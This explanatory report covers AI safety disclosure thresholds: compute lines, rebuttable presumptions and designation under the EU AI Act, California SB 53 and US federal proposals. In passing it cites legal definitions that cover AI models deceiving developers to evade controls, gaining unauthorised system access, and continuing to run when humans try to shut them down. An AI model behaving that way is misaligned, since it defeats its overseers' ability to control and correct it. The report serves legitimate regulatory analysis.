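# Threshold rules for AI safety disclosure: which models, developers and business ties must report

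## What a disclosure threshold decides

Safety disclosure rules are laws that require developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a regulator or the public what risks they have found in their models, what tests they ran, what safeguards they use and what incidents have occurred. These laws rarely apply to every company that trains a model. Each has a trigger, the fact that brings the duty into force. The trigger is usually a threshold, meaning that the duty applies above a set value of some measured quantity, such as the amount of computing used in training or the developer's revenue. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules. The US Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none.

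Legislators have turned to disclosure largely because they know so little about what they are regulating. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that a government may entrench bad policy by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it, and public bodies check their claims. On that view, a badly placed threshold either exempts developers who could have supplied evidence or makes others spend money on reports that add no useful evidence.

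### One finished training run

Suppose a company has just finished training a large language model on several thousand chips, and its lawyers must decide whether it owes anyone a report. No outsider has seen the model, and nothing has gone wrong. The engineers want to start using it next week to write the company's own code, and the sales team wants customers in California, New York and Germany by spring.

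A company needs to know three things about every law that might apply to it: whether it is covered, what it must disclose if it is, and what can happen afterwards, such as a fine or an order to stop. A disclosure threshold decides whether the company is covered. Other parts of a law also contain numbers, which are easy to confuse with that threshold. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in the autumn of 2026, and press reports focused on one figure in it: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if harm on that scale were a foreseeable and imminent risk. The figure does not affect who must report. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to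 limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, a covered developer whose models came nowhere near that level would still have to publish transparency reports and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents.

A company's lawyers may also need to check whether a threshold applies before the company finishes training a model. The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's compute criterion, or of the provider knowing that it will, and a company that plans its training budget usually knows before the run ends. The main bill in the US House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a sufficiently large model or has "initiated training" of one. SB 53 uses the same idea. Coverage can therefore begin on the first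 day of a run, months before the model is finished.

### What a covered developer must disclose

The lightest duty is for a developer to notify a regulator that it has, or will soon have, a covered model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public registry.

A safety framework is a standing document that the developer publishes and must follow. It explains how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model. A transparency report covers one model, and the developer publishes it when releasing that model. The FRONTIER Act would require the report to cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and would let the developer redact trade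 secrets and anything that endangers security.

Incident reports go to the regulator. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists what counts as an incident: theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control over the model, and deception by the model to get round its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

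SB 53 requires the larger developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, which cover the period when a model is used inside the company and customers have no access to it. For the company with the finished training run, this is the duty that could matter next week, well before any transparency report is due.

The heaviest duty is the independent audit, in which an outsider checks what the developer claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they comply with the law. Very large ones would also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This organization would have access to unredacted records at any time.

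Two laws with the same thresholds and the same audit duty could yield very different information, depending on who may perform the audits. Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that they could certify themselves. He cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft forbids any payment that depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive for leniency. Bullock's worry still stands, because a lab could switch to a more lenient auditor the following year.

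Thresholds can also determine which duties apply to each covered developer. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also need a framework, registration and a yearly audit, and would have to report risks from internal use. Very large developers would also undergo continuous outside assessment.

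### The families of threshold

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, sorts possible thresholds into four categories by the kind of fact they are based on.

Some thresholds rest on properties of the developer, such as its revenue, its headcount or whether it is a university. An accountant can check these, but their weakness is that they are the same whichever model the company is working on. Others rest on the money or computing power used to make the model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Thresholds on properties of the model concern what it can do, which somebody has to test after it is built. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill of this kind that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced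 in September 2026. The bill defines the "superintelligence" it would ban partly by abilities, including gaining unauthorised access to secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Thresholds on impact concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model or how much harm it has done. The EU AI Act includes the number of registered users among the criteria that the Commission may weigh.

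A fifth family of threshold rules covers ties between companies. A laboratory with little revenue of its own may have a very rich parent, and a test of the laboratory's accounts alone would treat it as small. Laws deal with this by defining affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. The FRONTIER Act would count a developer's revenue and AI spending together with those of its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

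The choice among these families is largely about timing. Compute and revenue can be measured early, when a report could still change a decision about release, but they don't measure danger directly. Evidence of impact shows danger about as directly as possible, but only after the harm has occurred. Test results fall in between. The working group favoured combining compute with other measures for most purposes. The American laws do this, using a compute threshold to define frontier developers and a monetary threshold to identify the large ones among them.

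### FLOP and powers of ten

Laws count training compute in arithmetic operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, which is enormous, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Two companies can therefore use the same compute to train a model at very different speeds.

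The laws express the totals as powers of ten because the full numbers are too long to write out. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and raising the exponent by one, to 10^26, multiplies it by ten. A cluster of chips that performed 10^18 operations every second without a pause would finish 10^25 operations in about 116 days and 10^26 in a little over three years.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. US state law and the FRONTIER Act define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be four times over the EU threshold but less than halfway to the American one. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but would not yet have the American duties that depend on having a frontier model.

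### The instruments and where they stand

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main dates | Disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Entered into force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Notice to the Commission, technical documentation, reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use |
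| New York RAISE Act | Enacted and amended, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; amended 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Passed in 2026 | A regime similar to California's |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Promulgated 21 January 2025; effective 22 January 2026 | Report to the science ministry on how the developer assesses and reduces risk |
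| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in House committee | Introduced 23 July 2026; revised summary 19 November 2026 | Registration, framework, transparency reports, incident reports, reports of risk from internal use, audits |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Private draft, under revision | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, outside evaluation |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Under negotiation, no public text | Press reports from September 2026 | Proof, on request, that a developer takes reasonable precautions |

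California's SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks, as Ziosi notes, so a company that has prepared for California's law has done much of the work needed to comply with the others. Whether the three state laws survive in their present form depends on preemption, the power of a federal statute to displace state law on the same subject.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. That draft contained a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill followed in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

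As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The July summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was still unpublished when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him, and that her version adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little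 human involvement.

The change matters for thresholds because the July wording would probably have barred states from imposing framework duties on developers below the federal line. A floor might allow such duties, but someone would have to define "more protective," a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, a state law could cover twice as many companies but require half as much of each, and the phrase alone doesn't determine whether that law would stand.

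Anthropic's draft would also displace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides whether to block a model after a warning, and how quickly. The House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 on a full written finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, from The News International, gives his argument some support. It reports that export-control restrictions forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from 12 June, and that the company restored access on 1 July. However, the FRONTIER Act would also make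 its own procedure the only federal way to block a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. After the criticism, Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Less is certain about the Senate proposal, which is public only through press accounts. The News International names Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as its drafters. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and a power for the commerce secretary to request proof of those steps. If that power survives, disclosure would partly depend on a government request, whereas the other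 instruments mostly tie it to a release, an incident or a calendar date. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, can still veto bills. Cruz has said he hopes for a bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In early December, however, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their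 sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which core ideas a final bill would contain or whether it should displace state law. New York's act takes effect on 1 January whatever Congress does.

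## Bright lines, rebuttable presumptions and case-by-case judgement

EU and American state laws both start from a count of training operations, but the count has different legal force in each. In California, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of what it can do. In the EU, a company whose model passes 10^25 may argue to the European Commission that the model is too weak to warrant the heaviest duties. The Commission may also impose those duties on models below that threshold.

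### Four devices

A conclusive bright line is the simplest kind of rule. Whether a company must report depends on one stated fact, such as whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations. A company that meets the test must report even if it can prove that its model is harmless.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the company also checks a stated fact. If the fact is true, the company must report unless it disproves the conclusion that the law draws from that fact. Company law uses similar presumptions, for example that the holder of a large block of shares controls a firm unless the holder shows otherwise.

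Under designation, the regulator is responsible for examining a particular model and deciding that its developer must report. The developer does not have to report unless the regulator makes that decision.

An open standard describes the relevant models in general terms, such as those that pose "an unreasonable risk", and leaves developers to judge whether theirs qualify. A regulator or court may later reassess that judgement. The duty of care that US senators were negotiating in September 2026 would be an open standard.

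The approaches can give very different results for two imaginary companies, Northgate and Alder. Northgate uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a language model that is worse than its rivals at nearly everything. Alder uses 6 × 10^24 to train one that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. A bright line at 10^25 requires Northgate to report but not Alder. A presumption at the same figure lets Northgate argue that it should be exempt, but still doesn't cover Alder. A regulator with a power of designation would probably ignore Northgate and could designate Alder if someone had told it about Alder's model. An open standard requires only Alder to report, but Alder makes the first judgement about its own model and has an obvious interest in deciding that it need not report.

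The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), gives the standard account of why bright-line rules get some cases wrong. He gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the diners. The ban is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog that would annoy nobody. It is also under-inclusive, because it allows plenty of other things that annoy diners. Schauer treats these faults as inherent in rules rather than as bad drafting, because any rule rests on a generalisation that holds for most cases and fails for some. If the waiter could admit every dog he thought harmless, the restaurant would no longer have a rule.

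A compute threshold rests on the generalisation that the models with the most training are the most capable, and therefore the most dangerous. It is over-inclusive when it covers Northgate's model and under-inclusive when it misses Alder's. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) favour a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, but they accept that it will miss some dangerous models. They discuss the real case of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. Its users reversed its goal so that it looked for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised scientific models can need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them.

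A right of rebuttal corrects only over-inclusion, because only companies above the threshold use it. Designation can correct under-inclusion. A legislature worried about both errors needs both devices, and the EU has adopted both.

### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, compares the costs of the two approaches. He distinguishes them by when officials work out what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because officials set the limit before anyone drove. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards, for each driver who comes before it, what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write because the drafters must study cases in advance, including some that will never arise, while standards take more work to apply because every driver, lawyer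 and judge has to work out what the words mean on a given road. People can also learn what a rule requires more easily, so they are more likely to act as the law intends.

Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often. Let *R* be the extra cost of writing a rule rather than a standard, and *s* the saving each time someone applies the rule. The rule is cheaper overall once it has been applied more than *R*/*s* times. For example, a rule that costs $4 million more to write and saves $50,000 in legal and expert fees per use breaks even after 80 uses.

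At first sight, this favours standards for frontier AI, because few companies train such models, each releases only a few a year, and the models differ in what they can do, who can use them and what safeguards they have. It might take years to apply a rule eighty times, and by then the field could have changed so much that legislators would have to rewrite the rule and pay the drafting cost again.

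The number of frontier models understates how many companies a reporting rule affects, because every company that trains a model of any size has to check whether it is covered. Most will find that they aren't. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no specific test, and that companies need conditions which are "simple to check" because so many of them must assess whether the Act applies to them. The Commission therefore also chose a compute figure for identifying general-purpose models, while conceding that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability.

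A second reason for a rule is that a regulator cannot judge a model it has not heard of, and a company that has trained one privately may be the only party that knows it exists. If the law required companies to report any of their models that posed an unreasonable risk, a company that stayed silent could say it had judged the risk acceptable, and the regulator would have to prove that judgement wrong. A company could not use that defence for failing to report a model above a compute threshold.

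Case-by-case judgement makes more sense once the regulator knows about a model. The tests a developer ought to run and the safeguards it needs depend on the particular model, and few models raise those questions in any year. California's SB 53 works roughly this way. Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on the number of operations used to train it, and each developer then writes its own framework for managing its frontier models' risks.

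A bright line also encourages avoidance, because a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and have nothing to report. A regulator's judgement is harder to avoid, but an official who can choose which companies to burden may favour some and punish others. Schauer counts the limits that rules place on officials among the main reasons for having rules. That reason has some force for disclosure, where a designation can oblige a company to hand over sensitive information about its best product.

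### An example with thirty models

Suppose companies release 30 models in a year and 6 are dangerous, though nobody yet knows which. Twelve models fall above a compute line, 5 of them dangerous, and 18 fall below it, 1 of them dangerous. The line is therefore over-inclusive by 7 models and under-inclusive by 1.

Let *c* be the cost of disclosure for one model, including the developer's work in preparing it and the regulator's work in reading it. Let *h* be the expected loss when a dangerous model escapes disclosure, and assume for simplicity that disclosure prevents this loss. The line then costs 12*c* + *h*, while making everyone report costs 30*c*. The line costs less when *h* is below 18*c*, which is the cost of extending the duty to the 18 smaller models to find the one dangerous model among them.

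If nobody has to report, the total loss is 6*h*, which exceeds the loss under the bright line once *h* is more than 2.4*c*. So in this example, the bright line is the best of the three policies when the loss from a missed danger is between 2.4 and 18 times the cost of a disclosure.

The result is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. If a disclosure costs $1 million, the upper limit on *h* is $18 million. The damage in Anthropic's draft bill is $1 billion, far above that limit, but *h* also has to reflect how likely the damage is and how likely a report would be to prevent it. If the missed model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage that disclosure would have averted, *h* is $10 million and the line is better. At 2%, *h* is $20 million and everyone should report. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within one percentage point, so a legislature cannot use the calculation to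 decide where to put its line, though it does show which facts the choice depends on.

One of those facts is the number of models below the line. Pistillo and colleagues report that only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time they wrote. If the example had 200 models in total and the line still missed only one dangerous one, the line would be better whenever *h* was below 188*c*. Pistillo and colleagues add that wider coverage burdens regulators as well as developers. An agency that receives 200 reports may read them badly, which would weaken the assumption that disclosure prevents harm.

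Now suppose companies can rebut the presumption at a cost of *r* per model, which again includes the work on both sides. Assume that every developer of a harmless model succeeds and that no developer of a dangerous model tries. In the table, *r* is a quarter of *c*.

| Policy | Total cost | If *h* = 3*c* | If *h* = 10*c* | If *h* = 25*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | 6*h* | 18*c* | 60*c* | 150*c* |
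| Everyone reports | 30*c* | 30*c* | 30*c* | 30*c* |
| Bright line | 12*c* + *h* | 15*c* | 22*c* | 37*c* |
| Line with rebuttal | 5*c* + 7*r* + *h* | 9.75*c* | 16.75*c* | 31.75*c* |
| Everyone presumed dangerous, with rebuttal | 6*c* + 24*r* | 12*c* | 12*c* | 12*c* |

Rebuttal saves 7(*c* − *r*), so it is worth offering whenever it costs less than the disclosure it replaces. It also raises the value of *h* above which universal reporting is cheaper than the line, from 18*c* to 25*c* − 7*r*. If rebuttal is cheap and reliable, a legislature could presume every model dangerous and exempt those shown to be harmless (bottom row), which would cost less than the line with rebuttal whenever *h* exceeded 5.25*c*. The compute line is useful partly because nobody yet has a cheap and reliable way to prove a model harmless.

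Even one mistake can outweigh the savings. Suppose the developer of one dangerous model also files a rebuttal and the regulator wrongly accepts it. Compared with a plain bright line, the right of rebuttal now saves 8(*c* − *r*), or 6*c*, but adds a loss of *h*. If *h* = 10*c*, one mistake in eight decisions leaves society worse off than having no right of rebuttal. This is a good reason to put a high burden of proof on the company.

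### The EU procedure, step by step

The procedure concerns only general-purpose models. The European Commission takes a model to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This test is weaker than any of the four devices because it is only guidance and can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, would meet the test but would not be general-purpose, because it performs a single narrow task. A company that disagrees with the guidance can take its case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the Act is final.

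The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the text as amended to July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. The model may have "high-impact capabilities", defined elsewhere in the Act as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can amend that figure.

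Northgate's first duty is the two-week notice to the European Commission, which expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. Northgate must itself supply the evidence that it meets the threshold, by reporting its estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.0 × 10^25, and explaining how it reached that figure. If the estimate had been below the threshold, Northgate would have had to keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rose.

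Alder's position is less clear. Read literally, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires notice of any model that has high-impact capabilities, whatever compute went into it. But under a narrower reading in a footnote to the guidelines, only a compute figure can oblige a company to notify until the Commission adopts other benchmarks. So if Alder's model matches the most advanced ones, Alder may already have the heavier duties of safety testing and incident reporting without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

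**Arguments in rebuttal.** When it files its notice, Northgate may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it carries the burden of proof. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises companies to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. Only arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption can succeed. Officials also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company with a model at 3 × 10^25 has less to explain than one with a model at 3 × 10^26.

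The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so Northgate's chances improve as its rivals advance, even if its own model stays the same. Promises of good safeguards will not help, because in the Commission's view a capable model still poses the risk even with strong safeguards, which count only towards the company's duty to reduce that risk.

The timing of notification makes rebuttal difficult. If Northgate gave notice before training, as the guidelines expect, it did not yet know that its model would be clumsy. It could offer only a forecast, and companies that spend so much on a model usually expect it to perform well. Article 52 lets a company present arguments "with its notification" and offers a later reassessment only if the Commission has designated its model. A company that discovers the weakness after notifying has no obvious second chance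 in the text, so rebuttal is least available for the kind of over-inclusion it is best suited to correct.

If Northgate fails to prove its point, the Commission must reject its arguments. Before doing so, the Commission sends Northgate a draft of the decision, and Northgate may respond to it and see the file. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and filing arguments does not suspend them. Rebuttal in the EU therefore costs more than in the thirty-model example, because Northgate pays for compliance while it waits as well as for its arguments. If it has spent half of *c* by the time the Commission decides, success saves only the other half.

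Northgate's duties end on the day the Commission informs it of an acceptance. The company must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on misleading or seriously incomplete information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the same model later on other grounds.

**Designation.** To reach Alder, the Commission has to act first, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The burden is now on the Commission, which must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria. In Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the list, the first criteria are the inputs to training: the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the dataset,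 and the compute, which may instead be indicated by the estimated cost, time or energy of training. The rest cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can do, including its autonomy and the tools it can use, and how widely it has spread. The Annex includes its own presumption about spread, that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

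The Commission judges the listed criteria together, without a scoring system. Designation is therefore a standard, though companies can see from the criteria roughly what officials will consider. Alder's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, so it has no extra duties under this route for the months when its model went unnoticed.

After six months, Alder may ask the Commission to reassess the designation, and the burden moves to Alder. Its request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, so Alder cannot simply repeat that the first decision was wrong. If the Commission keeps the designation, Alder must wait another six months before asking again.

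A company that passes 10^25 and does not notify the Commission faces harsher treatment. The Commission can designate its model once it finds out, the duties date back to when the model passed the threshold, and the company may be fined. This gives companies near the threshold a reason to notify even when their compute estimates are uncertain.

### The public record so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and to keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official list appears to be public, nor does any confirmed notification, designation or decision on a company's arguments in rebuttal.

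This is weak evidence about what has happened in private. Companies file their notices through a confidential platform with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. So the Commission may have received many notices and decided several cases without outsiders knowing. Without the list, an outsider cannot tell whether a company accepted its classification, successfully contested it or failed to notify.

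Enforcement is under way, though not visibly on this point. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions it had sent in late August about their safety and security measures. The Commission did not name the companies. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law or that its model has systemic risk.

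The Commission now has more ways of hearing about a model like Alder's. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the scientific panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. The Commission has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to report suspected breaches. These routes matter more for designation than for the presumption, because designation depends entirely on someone bringing the model to the Commission's attention.

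### No rebuttal in the American states

Northgate could contest its model's classification before the European Commission, but California, New York and Illinois offer no similar process. If Northgate had used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its weak model, the model would count as a frontier model under state law, and Northgate would have to publish the required reports. It could include evidence of the model's weakness in those reports, but it would still have to publish them.

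There are decent reasons for this choice. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so it covers fewer weak models and leaves fewer companies with a good case for exemption. Publishing documents and reporting incidents also costs less than defending a contested technical case before a regulator. Someone would also have to decide such cases. The AI Office has technical staff to do so, whereas California's confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

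Under-inclusion is the more serious problem. Alder's model, at 6 × 10^24 operations, is far below the American line, and SB 53 gives no California agency the power to designate it. A legislature that distrusts official discretion can add a second bright line for a particular danger. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Pistillo and colleagues note. This works fairly well for biology, where the training data identify a recognisable class of model. A similar line for Alder would be much harder to draw, because nearly every large language model trains on computer code.

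## Counting training compute and setting the line

A company has to estimate a model's training compute because chips do not record the total number of operations used to train it. The company can calculate the figure from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Estimating from the model

For most large language models, training compute is roughly

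*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the number of operations that training uses per parameter for each token. A parameter is a number by which the model multiplies an incoming signal before adding the result to a running sum. This multiplication and addition make 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass, when the model processes a token to produce a prediction. The computer then works backward through the model to find how to reduce the error in that prediction. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each incoming signal, and it needs the second result to repeat the process for the preceding layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass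 takes 4 operations and the whole cycle takes 6.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

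Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Unused parameters add no computation, so *N* includes only the active ones. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, even if it had a trillion parameters in total.

The formula omits part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. The European Commission accepts 6*ND* for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, if they have far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost any language model meets that condition. But *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites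 for the formula, applies the one-twelfth test to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, which is usually in the thousands. If a model 16,000 values wide were trained only on texts of 100,000 tokens, the omitted part would add about half as much compute again, and a company relying on the Commission's footnote could leave it out. The error is much smaller for ordinary training on shorter texts.

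### Estimating from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend some time waiting for data and for one another. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a company trains a small language model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

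The two methods give different estimates for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours and a utilisation of roughly 40%, which give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than 6*ND* gives. Both estimates fall on the same side of every threshold in force, but for a model nearer to a threshold, the choice of method could determine whether it crosses.

The Commission lets companies use any method they judge accurate to within 30% and expects them to document their assumptions. The tolerance is useful because companies have to make the first estimate before training starts. But it also means that a company that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 has no duty to notify, although the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold but within the permitted error.

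### What counts towards the total

Developers keep training a model after the first long run, called pre-training. They fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Under SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, total training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The Commission's general rule is that companies should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also lists examples, but California's definition doesn't specify whether most of them count.

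| Operations spent on | EU test at 10^25 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data (text or other data that a model produces for training) | Count, including samples the company discards | No express rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No express rule |
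| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Need not count | No express rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | No express rule |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count | No express rule |
| Training models whose weights the company merges into the new one | Count | No express rule |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | Counts in full, as does integer arithmetic |

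The Commission uses a narrower count for its 10^23-operation test of whether a model is general-purpose. That count includes only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, so it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

**Later training.** Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for counting only pre-training compute. They note that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training, and that companies fine-tune the same model so often that repeated measurement would be impractical. They also consider the compute used in later training too small to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

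This last argument is weaker now. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale". If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a count of pre-training alone would leave it outside the American laws, and other companies could avoid those laws by moving work from the first stage to the second. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting both stages, including compute that the developer "intends to use" but has not yet used.

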